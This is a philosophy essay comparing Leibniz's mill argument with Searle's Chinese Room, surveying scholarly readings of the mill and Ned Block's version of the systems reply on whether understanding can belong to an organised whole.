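# Leibniz's mill and the systems reply: can understanding reside in the relations among parts?

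## Leibniz's mill, Searle's room and the question they share

In the thought experiment known as Leibniz's mill, which the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described in 1714, a visitor walks around inside a machine that supposedly thinks and finds only parts pushing one another. Leibniz concluded that no machine perceives. In the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program, and understands nothing of what he writes. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a machine understand. The most common answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that the organised whole understands, even though the man, who is one part of it, does not. This reply also bears on Leibniz's argument, because his visitor looks at the parts one by one.

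### The mill

The mill appears in section 17 of the *Monadology*, a short French text of ninety numbered paragraphs. Leibniz wrote it in the summer and autumn of 1714, apparently for Nicolas Remond, a correspondent who wanted to know more about his theory of substance, but he never sent it or gave it a title. Strickland recounts in *The Monadology* that the name came from Heinrich Köhler, who published a German translation in 1720.

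Leibniz argues in *Monadology* that nobody can explain perception, or anything that depends on it, by "figures and motions". He imagines a machine built to think, feel and perceive, then enlarged in proportion until a person can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that we must look for perception in a simple substance, not in a composite or a machine.

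Leibniz starts by supposing that the machine perceives, then asks what inside it could explain this. The visitor finds no explanation. Strickland makes this point against Charles Landesman, a modern defender of the argument, who says that the visitor fails to find any thoughts or perceptions. Leibniz did not make that claim.

Enlarging the machine to the size of a mill is a fair move because of what people around 1700 meant by a mechanical explanation, which was one that cites the size, shape and motion of parts that act on one another by contact. The chemist Robert Boyle had set out this programme forty years earlier. In *The Grounds for and Excellence of the Corpuscular or Mechanical Philosophy*, he named two basic principles, matter and motion, and explained everything else about bodies by the ways in which matter divides, moves and fits together. He valued such explanations for their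 clarity. Once people learn that the earth has come between the moon and the sun, they stop looking for a hidden power that darkens the moon. Similarly, someone who asks how a watch strikes the hours wants to know by what means it does so, which the watchmaker's name doesn't tell him.

Boyle also held that the same laws apply at every scale. A pebble and a rock fall alike, and it would be silly to say that mechanics explains a town clock but not a pocket watch. Leibniz's opponents can therefore accept the enlargement without weakening their position, because on their own view the large machine works exactly as the small one did and its parts are just easier to see.

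The mechanists took account of how bits of matter fit together. Boyle compared the properties of particles to the letters of the alphabet, since a couple of dozen letters, variously combined, suffice for every book in a great library. His explanations already relied mostly on organisation, meaning the pattern of relations among a system's parts, as distinct from what the parts are made of. Boyle applied this scheme only to bodies, but others extended it to minds. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, identifies Leibniz's opponents as people who thought that the sizes and shapes of impenetrable particles, set moving mainly by impact, completely explain what a material thing does. Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, points out that every materialist explanation of the day was mechanical. Anyone who showed that perception has no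 mechanical explanation would therefore have shown, by the standards of 1714, that it has no material explanation.

Leibniz's conclusion also depends on terms that he uses in his own way. A *simple substance*, or monad, is a thing without parts. It therefore has no extension or shape and cannot be divided, so nobody could walk around inside it as Leibniz imagines doing in the mill. An *aggregate* is a thing made up of other things. Leibniz's example, in a letter that Strickland quotes, is a flock of sheep, which counts as one thing only because some mind groups the sheep by what they have in common. A mill is an aggregate in this sense, and for Leibniz so is any body considered merely as matter, including a brain.

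Leibniz defines *perception*, the third term, as a passing state that "involves and represents a multitude in the unity", meaning that many things are represented in a single undivided subject. His example is that even the slightest thought we notice has some variety in its object, though the thinker is one. Perception so defined has little to do with eyes and ears. Leibniz also requires little for one thing to represent another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* cites his definition, which requires only a constant and regular relation between what we can say of each, as a map represents a country.

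For Leibniz, a perception need not be conscious. He calls the awareness of one's own perceptions apperception, and he argues that in a faint or a dreamless sleep we perceive without it. A person who wakes is at once aware of perceptions, and a perception can arise naturally only from an earlier perception, just as a motion can arise only from an earlier motion. The sleeper must therefore have been perceiving all along without noticing. Leibniz then ranks simple substances by what they can do beyond merely perceiving. Bare monads only perceive, in a permanent stupor; the souls of animals have clearer perceptions, with memory; human minds also reason.

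### The Chinese Room

Searle directed his argument at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because his team had supplied them with a "script", a store of information about what normally happens in restaurants.

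In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) disputed enthusiasts' claims that a machine running one of Schank's programs literally understands the story and that the program explains how human beings understand stories. He did not dispute that the programs worked. He called the general position behind these claims *strong AI*, which holds that a computer with the right program really is a mind, and literally understands and has other cognitive states. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind. He meant his argument to cover any program, not just Schank's.

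Searle asks what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. He imagines himself locked in a room. He reads no Chinese, and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English instructions, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the symbols in that batch. The rules are purely formal, by which Searle means only that he can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes.

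Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. For contrast, Searle adds that the same people hand the man stories and questions in English, which he answers because he understands them. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good.

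Searle takes it to be obvious that in this situation he does not understand a word of the Chinese. He does everything with the Chinese symbols that Schank's machine does, so the machine has nothing that he lacks. If following the program gives him no understanding, then running it gives none to anything else. Philosophers often restate the point using the linguistic terms *syntax*, the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics*, what the symbols mean. The man has the syntax of the Chinese symbols, but on Searle's view nothing he does with it will ever yield the semantics.

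The *operator* is the person who carries out the program by hand. The *system* is the operator together with the rules, the stored symbols and the working notes. An *implementation* of a program is a physical process whose states and changes match the program's steps, so a man with a pencil can implement a program as a silicon chip can. In the *internalised system*, a variant Searle also describes, the operator memorises the rules and the data and does every step in his head.

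It was never quite clear whether the computer or the program was supposed to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank credited his group's computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper, but in the body he credited the program, which he called SAM. The difference hardly matters in a laboratory, but it matters in Searle's room because a man runs the program there, and we can ask him whether he understands.

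### Perception, understanding and consciousness

Many readers take both thought experiments to be about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Searle's room updates the mill to a brain so huge that one could walk between the neurons. A visitor would see at best squirts of neurotransmitter, and nothing to explain conscious experience. Crane objects that the mill is about what Leibniz calls perception, which is closer to what philosophers now call thought or mental representation. Leibniz explicitly separates perception from consciousness.

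The text supports Crane. Leibniz draws the distinction in section 14, three sections before the mill, and faults the followers of Descartes for ignoring perceptions of which we are not aware. His wording does vary. Lodge notes that when Leibniz uses the mill in the *New Essays*, his reply to John Locke, he places "sense and thought" beyond mechanical explanation and doesn't mention perception. The confusion also does little harm in one direction. The argument starts from perception, but if it works for perception, it also works for consciousness. This is because section 17 covers perception and whatever depends on it, and for Leibniz that includes consciousness, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* entry describes as "reflective knowledge" of an inner state.

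The 1980 version of Searle's argument is about understanding a language. Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His argument needs only the clear cases at either end, and he says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing. He knows what English words mean, for example that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and he lacks this knowledge of Chinese. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. Beliefs have it because they are always about something, and so does a desire for a piece of chocolate.

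Searle gave consciousness more prominence later. In 2010 he described himself as having shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese room objects that the original argument does not directly support this restatement. The objection seems fair about consciousness, which the 1980 argument hardly depends on, but less fair about intentionality, which Searle mentioned in the first sentences of his abstract.

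We can find, or at least imagine, each of these states without the others. A dreamless sleeper has perceptions in Leibniz's sense but is conscious of nothing. Leibniz's example of animal memory is a dog that sees a stick, remembers the pain and runs away howling. The dog plainly feels something but understands no language. Someone might also hold that a computer could understand Chinese without experiencing anything. So a result about one of the three does not apply to the others without further argument.

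Perception is also by far the least demanding. Leibniz thought that every simple substance perceives the entire universe. On this view, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the monads in an apple represent every grain of sand on Mars, though nobody would say that the apple can read a story. Leibniz's perception and Searle's understanding both involve representation, in that something inside a thinker is about something else. Both men doubt that the workings of a machine, as each describes them, could produce this.

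### The common question

Leibniz's mill and Searle's room both raise the question of whether the arrangement of a system's parts can give the whole a mental state that none of the parts has. The state is perception for Leibniz and understanding Chinese for Searle. It has to be specified because one part of Searle's room, the operator, does think. He has beliefs, gets bored and reads English, but neither he nor the rule book nor the scraps of paper understand Chinese.

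The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both Leibniz's mill and "The Game", a 1961 Soviet short story by Anatoly Mickevich, among the forerunners of Searle's argument. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium. For four hours, each does small calculations on binary numbers from one neighbour and passes the results to another. The next day they learn that together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

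Leibniz's answer is no, because he holds that only a thing without parts can perceive. Any perception associated with a machine must therefore belong to some simple substance and not to the machinery. According to the systems reply, the organised whole can understand even though no part of it does. Its many defenders include Ned Block, Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Jerry Fodor. The reply fits well with *functionalism*, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role and not because of the material that plays the role.

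Searle's own answer falls between these. He says that a machine could obviously think, since "we are precisely such machines". He therefore accepts that a whole made of unthinking parts can understand, and sees no need for a thinker without parts. But he holds that the whole must have the physical powers by which a brain produces understanding, and that running a program does not provide them. He leaves it to experiment to determine whether something with a different chemistry, such as a Martian, might have them too.

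The remaining answer is that nothing in the system thinks. Nobody in this dispute applies it to every system, since they all agree that people think. Searle applies it to the Chinese room, where he finds no understanding of Chinese in the man, the paper or the two together. Leibniz applies it to any machine considered merely as a machine. Mickevich's hero applies it to the stadium, because he decides that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

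## Leibniz: perception belongs only to a substance without parts

Leibniz does not explain in *Monadology* 17 why parts that push one another could never account for a perception. He gives more of his reasons in at least four other pieces that use the mill, dating from 1702 to about 1710. These also show that he was arguing against John Toland, a materialist who held that a suitable organisation of matter produces thought, and John Locke, who held that God might have given some matter the power to think.

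### Toland, Locke and the followers of Descartes

One of the mill passages is in a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, traces it to a dispute over Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, where Bayle had argued that bodies cannot feel. If feeling were essential to body, he reasoned, every body would feel. If it were instead a *modification*, a passing way of being like the roundness of a lump of wax, a body that lost it would gain another modification of the same kind, as a body that loses one colour gains another. But a body that loses feeling gains nothing of the kind. Toland objected in a letter, now lost, and Bayle replied in the dictionary's second edition. Leibniz heard of Toland's letter and sent Bayle his own answer to it. Three versions of Leibniz's letter survive. The longest, which may be a draft that he cut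 down before sending, has by far the fullest discussion of the mill.

According to Leibniz, Toland thought that matter can become able to think just as it can become round. On this view, a certain organisation of matter produces thought, and thought stops when that organisation is destroyed. Among Leibniz's opponents, Toland comes closest to the systems reply.

Leibniz answers that we would not find the origin of perception even if our eyes were sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies. We do not find it in a watch, though we can see all its parts, or in a mill, though we can walk among its wheels. A more refined machine differs from a mill only in degree. A machine might produce "the most wonderful things in the world", but we could never understand how it might perceive them. Toland's appeal to the fine structure of the brain therefore does not explain perception, since he agrees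 that small parts work by the same rules as large ones.

Leibniz also used the mill in a 1702 draft of a letter to Sophie Charlotte, the queen of Prussia, at whose court he and Toland debated the soul. He writes there that whatever traces, machines or motions we suppose in the brain, we will never find the source of perception or of reflection on oneself, "which is a truly internal action". Lodge points out that the *Monadology* passage lacks this last phrase, and some commentators now think the phrase is the key to the whole argument.

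Locke claimed in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that we cannot discover, without revelation, whether God has given "some systems of matter fitly disposed" a power to perceive and think. This posed a different problem, because Locke did not claim that organisation produces thought by itself. Leibniz replied in the *New Essays*, which he was writing in 1704. According to Duncan, Leibniz considers three possibilities in the preface: thought might result naturally from the structure of certain material things, it might belong to matter by a miracle, or the thing that thinks might not be material.

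Leibniz uses the mill against the materialist view that matter can think naturally. He writes that a thinking being is "not a mechanical thing like a watch or a mill", because we cannot conceive of sizes, shapes and motions combining to produce thought in a mass that had none before. He expected Locke to agree on this point, with some reason, since Locke had called it impossible to conceive that bare unthinking matter should produce a thinking being.

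Leibniz argues separately against the possibility that God adds thought to matter by miracle. He holds that God does not give things qualities haphazardly, and that any quality a thing has naturally must arise from what the thing is, in a way some creature could understand. If God added thought to matter, every ordinary thought would depend on a miracle, and Leibniz thinks we should not explain the natural world by miracles. He concludes that only something immaterial can think.

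The latest of the four pieces is a short Latin text, tentatively dated to 1710. Donald Rutherford translated it as *Reflections on the Souls of Beasts* (2014), and others call it *On the Souls of Men and Beasts*. Leibniz directed it at the followers of Descartes, who thought that animals are machines and perceive nothing. He agrees that a mere machine would perceive nothing, but because animals by every appearance do perceive, he concludes that they have souls.

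### The image in the mirror

Toland could have replied that a brain, unlike a mill, contains traces of the things a person has seen. Leibniz addresses this in the letter to Bayle, where he writes that nothing visible comes nearer to thought than an image in a mirror, and that a trace in the brain could be no more accurate. He points out that the mirror still perceives nothing, however accurate the image is.

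Leibniz concedes that the mirror *expresses*, in his terminology, the face in front of it, by the same kind of regular relation that lets a map represent a country. Duncan, like many scholars, takes this relation to be a match in structure. The image of the chin lies below the image of the mouth, as the chin lies below the mouth, and likewise for every other feature. A thing need not look like what it expresses. A musical score expresses a performance because the order and height of the notes on the page correspond to the order and pitch of the sounds.

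Expression in this sense is extremely common. Leibniz thinks there is no empty space and that every motion therefore affects every body, however distant. He writes in the *Monadology* that someone who could see everything might read in any one body what is happening everywhere. A pebble, considered merely as a body, therefore expresses the universe. If expression were enough for perception, the pebble would also perceive the universe.

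Leibniz needs a further condition, and he states it later in the same paragraph of the letter: perception is the expression of many things in one. Duncan reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Perception is expression in a simple substance.
2. A mirror, a brain or a mill can express other things, but it is not simple.
3. So a mirror, a brain or a mill cannot perceive.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an intuitive reason for the first premise. When a mirror reflects a person, its top represents the top of the body, its middle represents the middle, and the whole image is just a collection of these smaller images. Someone who looks at the same person, however, has a single representation of the whole body. On this account, a material thing can represent something only through the arrangement or properties of its parts, so its representations are always spread out like the mirror's.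 Leibniz calls each monad a "perpetual living mirror of the universe", but unlike a glass mirror, a monad has no parts over which an image could be spread.

A materialist might object that a mirror is a poor model of a brain, since nothing in the mirror uses the image. Leibniz answers that adding more mechanism wouldn't help. A surface never becomes a solid body, however often we fold it, and he thinks perception differs from mechanism just as completely. This comparison explains his view but doesn't prove it, because Toland could accept the point about folding and still doubt that perception differs from mechanism as a solid differs from a surface.

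### Why perception would have no mechanical explanation

Lodge finds the same argument structure in all the mill passages. Leibniz starts from the premise that size, shape and motion cannot explain perception, and concludes that mechanical matter cannot perceive. The inference depends on a principle that he held for most of his life. In 1669 he wrote to the philosopher Jakob Thomasius that we must not attribute to bodies any property whose cause we cannot derive from their essence. In 1691 he argued in a French journal that if the essence of body were extension, extension alone should account for everything about bodies.

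Most of his opponents could accept this principle. Burcher de Volder, a Cartesian who corresponded with Leibniz, used it against him, demanding to know how activity could follow from the nature of matter. Locke seems to have accepted it for the natural properties of bodies, but not for any that God might add. The premise is harder to justify. Leibniz's readers have found four reasons for accepting it in his texts.

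The simplest is that Leibniz relies on our inability to see how a mechanical explanation would go. Searle read him this way in 1983, and Duncan defends the reading for both the *Monadology* and the preface to the *New Essays*:

1. A machine has only sizes, shapes and motions, and whatever these combine to produce.
2. We cannot conceive how these could combine to produce a perception.
3. Whatever belongs to a thing naturally must be conceivable as arising from its nature.
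4. So perception does not belong naturally to a machine.

The wording of the preface fits this closely, and Leibniz gives no other reason in *Monadology* 17. Duncan also argues from the order of the sections. In section 16 Leibniz observes that even our slightest conscious thought has variety in its object, so anyone who already believes that the soul is simple should accept that there can be many things in one. This would not persuade a materialist, who doesn't believe that the soul is simple, so section 17 is there to rule out materialism. If the two sections together support the definition of perception as many things in one, section 17 cannot assume that definition.

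But Leibniz often distrusted arguments of this kind. Lodge quotes a reply to Bayle, also from 1702, in which he says we don't prove something impossible merely by saying that we cannot conceive it. We must show where it conflicts with reason, and we have not done so "when the difficulty is only one of imagination, and not of understanding". Wilson (1974), in *Leibniz and Materialism*, quotes a 1679 letter to the Cartesian Nicolas Malebranche that is even more awkward for Leibniz. In it he objects that perhaps only our ignorance separates mind from body, and that thought may include extension in some way unknown to us. A materialist could raise the same objection to the mill argument.

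Duncan replies that Leibniz rejected some inferences of this sort and accepted others. Leibniz called one of Descartes's arguments for the distinction between mind and body "so flimsy a sophism", but he was objecting to its move from what we can doubt to what is false. He attributed to Thomas Hobbes the argument that immaterial minds do not exist because we cannot conceive of them. Leibniz denied that they are inconceivable but did not dispute the inference. In the *New Essays* he distinguishes what we merely fail to understand, which we must not deny, from what is "absolutely unintelligible and inexplicable", which we may deny within the order of nature.

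As Duncan admits, Leibniz gives no general way to tell these apart, and a few lines before the mill he had used the same reasoning to deny that matter naturally has Newton's power of gravity. The reply to Bayle is hard to reconcile with this reading but does not refute it, since Leibniz may have fallen short of his own standard in a text as brief as section 17.

### One consciousness or one perceiver

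The other three readings each supply what the reply to Bayle demands, a positive feature of perception that conflicts with mechanism. Wilson proposes the unity of consciousness. Suppose that someone sees green and smells cabbage at the same moment. A scientist might locate the seeing in one part of the brain and the smelling in another, but this would not explain why the two belong to one experience. The argument would then run:

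1. The various things of which a person is conscious at one time belong to a single consciousness.
2. Every material mechanism divides into parts.
3. No description of those parts explains why there is a single consciousness.
4. So no mechanism explains conscious perception, and the conscious subject has no parts.

Wilson connects this with an argument that Immanuel Kant later examined and rejected. The best evidence for it comes from outside the mill passages. In one text Wilson quotes, Leibniz says that inner experience refutes the Epicureans, the ancient materialists who explained everything by atoms. He cites our consciousness of "this me" that notices what happens in the body, and concludes that we contain an indivisible substance.

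Lodge says he knows of no text in which Leibniz is concerned with the kind of unity Wilson has in mind. Leibniz's remark about the Epicureans seems to be some evidence of that concern, but it doesn't quite support Wilson's reading of the mill. Her reading requires Leibniz to derive the impossibility of explaining perception by figures and motions from our consciousness of the self, and in the remark he only lists the two as grounds, side by side.

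A more serious objection is that section 17 concerns all perception, including that of a dreamless sleeper. Leibniz had just distinguished perception from consciousness, so it would be odd if his case against the machine depended on consciousness. As Duncan notes, Wilson concedes that Leibniz is "extremely inexplicit" about the argument she attributes to him.

Blank (2010), in *On Interpreting Leibniz's Mill*, revives part of this approach using the letter to Bayle. Leibniz writes there that the machine can never *s'apercevoir* (in his spelling, *s'apperçoive*). Blank translates the verb as "apperceive", Leibniz's word for being aware of one's own perceptions, and links this to a distinction between two kinds of whole. A body has parts that lie outside one another, and each could exist without the rest. In early writings, Leibniz calls two things *connected* when neither can exist without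 the other, and says that connected things form one individual.

Blank finds an example of this in thought. A person cannot be aware of thinking something without being aware of the self that thinks it, nor be aware of that self without being aware of some thought. If so, no one could build a conscious thought from pieces that existed beforehand. Blank also quotes a preparatory note for the *New Essays*, in which Leibniz says that a mass whose parts lack perception cannot make "a whole that thinks". This is as direct a denial of the systems reply as Leibniz ever wrote, but the note gives no argument for it.

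Blank's account must also cover unconscious perception, and there he appeals only to plausibility. He argues that if our conscious states belong to an immaterial substance, it would be strange for our unconscious ones to belong to matter. This might persuade someone who already accepts the immaterial substance, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks the unconscious mind is the most machine-like thing about us.

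Lodge and Marc Bobro avoid the difficulty by dropping consciousness. In a joint paper of 1998 they based the argument on the unity of perception itself:

1. Perception is the representation of many things in a unity.
2. A machine consists of matter, which always has parts.
3. Nothing that has parts is a unity of the required kind.
4. So no machine perceives, and no mechanical explanation of perception is possible.

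This reading draws on Leibniz's definitions of a monad in section 1 of the *Monadology* and of perception in section 14. In section 17 he concludes that we must not look for perception in a "compound". The letter to Bayle gives the same definition of perception shortly after the mill and the mirror, and Duncan accepts a version of the reading for that letter.

Crane also agrees with Lodge and Bobro that the immediate target of section 17 is the view that any composite thing could perceive, whatever its material. Leibniz never mentions materialism in the *Monadology*, though he attacked it by name elsewhere. On this view, the argument implies that materialism is false, but showing this is not its purpose.

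Most of the difficulties with this reading concern what purpose the mill would serve. Lodge and Bobro write that Leibniz is "simply reminding us of what we already know". Blank wonders why anyone would need to imagine walking through a machine to draw a consequence from a definition. Leibniz also doesn't mention unity in section 17. And if Duncan is right that the section helps to establish the definition, this reading makes the argument circular.

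Lodge answers the charge of circularity by going back to section 13. By then Leibniz has argued that simple substances exist and that they change. In any gradual change something alters and something stays the same, so a simple substance must contain variety even though it has no parts. In section 14 Leibniz says that a passing state of this kind is what people call perception. He is giving a familiar name to something he has already argued for, so he does not have to defend a new definition in section 17.

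On Lodge's reading, Leibniz invites readers in section 16 to find such a state in themselves, and in section 17 he asks those tempted by materialism to see that no machine could have it. Leibniz appeals to conscious experience only as evidence. He excludes machines because perception requires one subject to represent many things, whether or not it does so consciously.

Lodge now thinks that he and Bobro overstated their case, and he recommends the reading with some caution. His reply does seem to clear Leibniz of arguing in a circle, but it leaves the materialist an obvious response. Toland could agree that a single thought has many objects but deny that anything follows about whether the thinker has parts. Leibniz says nothing in the mill passages to rule this out.

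### Active perception and passive matter

In the *Reflections on the Souls of Beasts*, Leibniz begins with matter and turns to simplicity only at the end. He says that bare matter has only two attributes: extension in space and antitypy, the attribute by which it occupies space, which he elsewhere identifies with impenetrability. Extension can vary only in size and shape, and antitypy only in place. None of these variations is an action. But perception "consists in some action", so we cannot deduce it from bare matter.

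Leibniz concludes that a mill or a clock taken by itself contains no principle that perceives, whether its parts are solid or fluid and however small they are. He infers that perception must come from something other than matter, and he calls this a soul. He adds only afterwards that the soul has no parts, reasoning that anything extended would involve matter again.

Lodge takes this text as the clearest evidence for a reading that most commentators had missed:

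1. Matter, as the mechanists conceive it, is purely passive.
2. A modification limits what a thing already is and adds nothing to it.
3. To perceive is to act.
4. So perceiving cannot be a modification of such matter.

The second premise comes from a 1703 letter to de Volder, where Leibniz says that modifications only limit things and do not increase them. Cutting a block of wood into a new shape limits its extension in a new way but gives it no new power to act. A machine of passive parts can receive motion from outside and pass it on, but it can't start any action of its own, however its maker arranges the parts.

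Leibniz used this reasoning several times. In Book 4 of the *New Essays* he returns to Locke's suggestion and says that powers such as thought cannot come from matter considered as wholly mechanical, because matter so considered is "purely passive". He had reason to expect Locke to agree, since Locke had written to Bishop Edward Stillingfleet that matter as such is "devoid of all activity". The phrase "a truly internal action" is from the draft to Sophie Charlotte. In the letter to Bayle he argues that thought is an action of a thing on itself, and that shapes and motions could never provide the basis for such an action.

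Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, extends this reading to the mill argument of the *Monadology*. She argues that Leibniz relies on the Cartesian principle that every quality of a thing must be a mode of its nature, together with the claim that perception is active and matter passive. Many commentators have thought that the argument relies on the unity of consciousness and on simplicity, but Rozemond holds that Leibniz himself did not see it that way.

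Lodge instead divides the texts between the two readings. He thinks the draft to Sophie Charlotte, the piece on animals, and perhaps the preface to the *New Essays* argue from activity, while *Monadology* 17 and the mill passage in the letter to Bayle argue from the unity of perception. The *Monadology* is the weakest text for Rozemond's view. Leibniz mentions action only in the last sentence of section 17, after he has reached his conclusion, when he says that the internal actions of simple substances consist in perceptions and their changes. Duncan observes that this is roughly the reverse of the letter, where Leibniz starts from the claim that thought is an internal action and concludes that it isn't mechanical.

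Wilson raises a different worry, that Leibniz did not believe the first premise. The argument from activity seems to work only if matter is essentially inert, as the Cartesians held, and Leibniz rejected this view. Myrdal (2024), in *Leibniz and the Metaphysics of Powers*, argues that for Leibniz force is essential to substance and is an activity, not merely a disposition to act. In the *New Essays*, Leibniz calls purely passive matter an "incomplete being" that we arrive at by abstraction.

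The argument is still fair, since Leibniz's opponents did think of matter as passive, and he was entitled to show them what followed. But the conclusion then applies to matter as they described it, and extending it to matter as Leibniz himself described it would require further argument.

### Leibniz's own reasons and the reasons he gave others

Duncan suggests that some of the disagreement arises because Leibniz was trying both to explain why machines cannot perceive and to persuade people who thought they could. In Duncan's account, Leibniz uses many of the same claims for both tasks, but in opposite orders.

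Leibniz's own reasoning starts from his definition of perception as expression in a simple substance. It follows that a machine cannot perceive, and therefore that nobody could explain perception by describing a machine. Toland would have rejected the definition, so Leibniz reverses the argument for him and Locke. He asks them to look at the mill, agree that they see nothing that would explain a perception, and infer that it is not naturally possible for a machine to perceive. Both arguments lead us to reject mechanical materialism, provided we also agree not to explain thought by miracles.

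The mill is meant to persuade. A large machine that obviously doesn't think is supposed to help us see that a small one couldn't think either, even if we have no theory of why. This fits the letter to Bayle, where the mill comes before the definition of perception. A materialist might be moved by the mill but would want to know why an explanation of perception is missing from it, and Leibniz's answer depends on a definition the materialist rejects.

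The best case for Leibniz probably combines the passages. Suppose, as Toland thought, that a machine's organisation produces its perceptions. If matter is as the mechanists describe it, organisation can make the machine's parts correspond to the parts of an object, and it can determine how motion passes from one part of the machine to another. Correspondence is not enough, because a mirror has it without perceiving, and neither is motion, because each part merely undergoes it, while perceiving is something the perceiver does. Size, shape and motion provide nothing else, and God will not supply what is missing by a continual miracle.

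This argument is considerably better than an appeal to what we happen to find inconceivable, because it gives a definite reason why each available resource falls short. Toland's best reply would be to question whether the list of resources is complete. A mirror's image doesn't guide anything the mirror does, and a mill that only grinds grain doesn't respond to what it represents. Leibniz would have to show that a machine that responded to what it represented, and whose representations guided its actions, would still have only correspondence and motion in the sense he had already dismissed.

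### What each reading implies for organised wholes

The readings differ greatly in how much they exclude. If Lodge and Bobro are right about section 17, Leibniz's argument rules out perception in anything that has parts, brains as well as mills. It makes no difference whether the parts are wheels, nerve cells or people with rule books, how they are organised or what powers they have. Wilson's version also covers every composite, but it rules out only conscious perception, unless something like Blank's argument extends it to unconscious perception.

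The inexplicability reading excludes less. On this reading, we cannot conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could produce a perception. The question is open again if matter has other powers, or if there are explanations that someone in 1714 could not have thought of.

The activity reading rules out perception only in passive matter. A defender of the systems reply could accept its premises and answer that real machines and brains are not made of passive matter. Even on Leibniz's own theory, no body is merely passive matter, since active substances are present everywhere in it. He therefore needs a separate argument that a collection of active things does not perceive.

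Hansen (2019), in *Worlds Apart*, separates the question of why *primary matter*, which is merely passive, lacks perception from the question of why an aggregate of *secondary matter*, which contains active substances, lacks it too. Hansen answers that a perceiver must have an organic unity, which depends on a notion of action.

Leibniz might try to answer the second question by appealing to internal action. Rozemond finds traces of a separate argument in which perception is an action of a thing on itself, unlike an external action, in which one thing acts on another. In a mill one wheel turns the next, so every action there seems external. But this depends on what we count as the thing that acts. If the mill is one thing, it acts on itself whenever one of its wheels turns another. To deny that this is an internal action, Leibniz would have to say that the mill is really many things, which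 is his view of aggregates in general. The argument from activity would then still need the premise about unity.

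## The systems reply: the whole understands, not the operator

According to Leibniz, Toland held only that a certain organisation of matter produces thought. Searle's opponents specified the organisation as the kind a running program gives a machine. They agreed with Searle that the operator understands no Chinese, but denied that this settles whether anything in the room does.

Searle had already heard this reply at Berkeley, and his 1980 article states it in full. As he reports it, its proponents ascribe understanding not to the operator but to the "whole system of which he is a part", which includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper and "data banks" of Chinese symbols.

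Defenders of strong AI could instead have insisted that the operator understands Chinese without knowing it. *Responding to Searle*, a textbook discussion, compares the operator to someone who plays chess under post-hypnotic suggestion and sincerely denies knowing the rules. But this answer would show at most that a computer could have the operator's peculiar kind of understanding, and defenders of strong AI wanted to show that it could understand Chinese as Chinese speakers do. The systems reply avoids this problem by conceding that the operator does not understand Chinese.

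### The operator as a central processor

Many defenders compare the operator to a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the component that carries out instructions one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1986 paper by the philosopher Georges Rey for the comparison, and Block develops it in detail in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. In his version of the room, the program fills a library of numbered books, and a blackboard shows a number. Suppose the number is 17 when a slip of paper comes in. The operator takes down book 17, looks up the shapes on the slip, and follows the instructions for what is currently on his scratch pad. He changes some marks on the pad, copies out some shapes for the people outside, and replaces the 17 on the board with 193, the number of the book he will open when the next slip arrives.

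The operator only has to read English and match shapes. The library, the pad and the board determine which answer is suitable and store a record of the conversation. The same question can therefore get a different answer an hour later, though the operator has learned no Chinese.

Block points out that a computer's CPU is just one chip among many, and he expects that the CPUs of any future thinking computers "will not themselves think". This challenges Searle's claim that in the room "the computer is me", which he uses to argue that Schank's machine has nothing he lacks. On Block's comparison, the computer is the whole room, and Searle is one of its chips.

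### Block's negative and positive components

Block divides the systems reply into a negative and a positive component. The negative component is the logical point that we cannot infer from "Bill does not understand Chinese" that the system he is part of does not understand it, just as we cannot infer from "Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea" that his company has never done so. The positive component is the claim that the system does understand Chinese. Block includes the man, the program, the board, the paper and the doors in the system.

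The negative component can be true while the positive one is false. Suppose Bill works for a florist that has only ever sold flowers. The company has sold no uranium, but it would be a mistake to infer this from the fact that Bill has sold none. Likewise, if only living nerve tissue can understand a language, Searle's conclusion about the room would be correct, but the operator's ignorance would still be a bad reason for it. The reverse combination is impossible, because if the system understands Chinese and the operator doesn't, Searle's inference goes from a true premise to a false conclusion.

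The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Searle's argument in a form that shows where the negative component applies:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The first premise concerns whatever runs the program. In the original room, the operator does not run it alone, since he could not answer anything without the library, the pad and the board. If the operator and his equipment run it together, the second premise concerns only part of what runs the program, and his ignorance of Chinese is no counterexample to strong AI. Searle tries to repair the argument with a variant in which the operator memorises everything, so that one man is the whole system.

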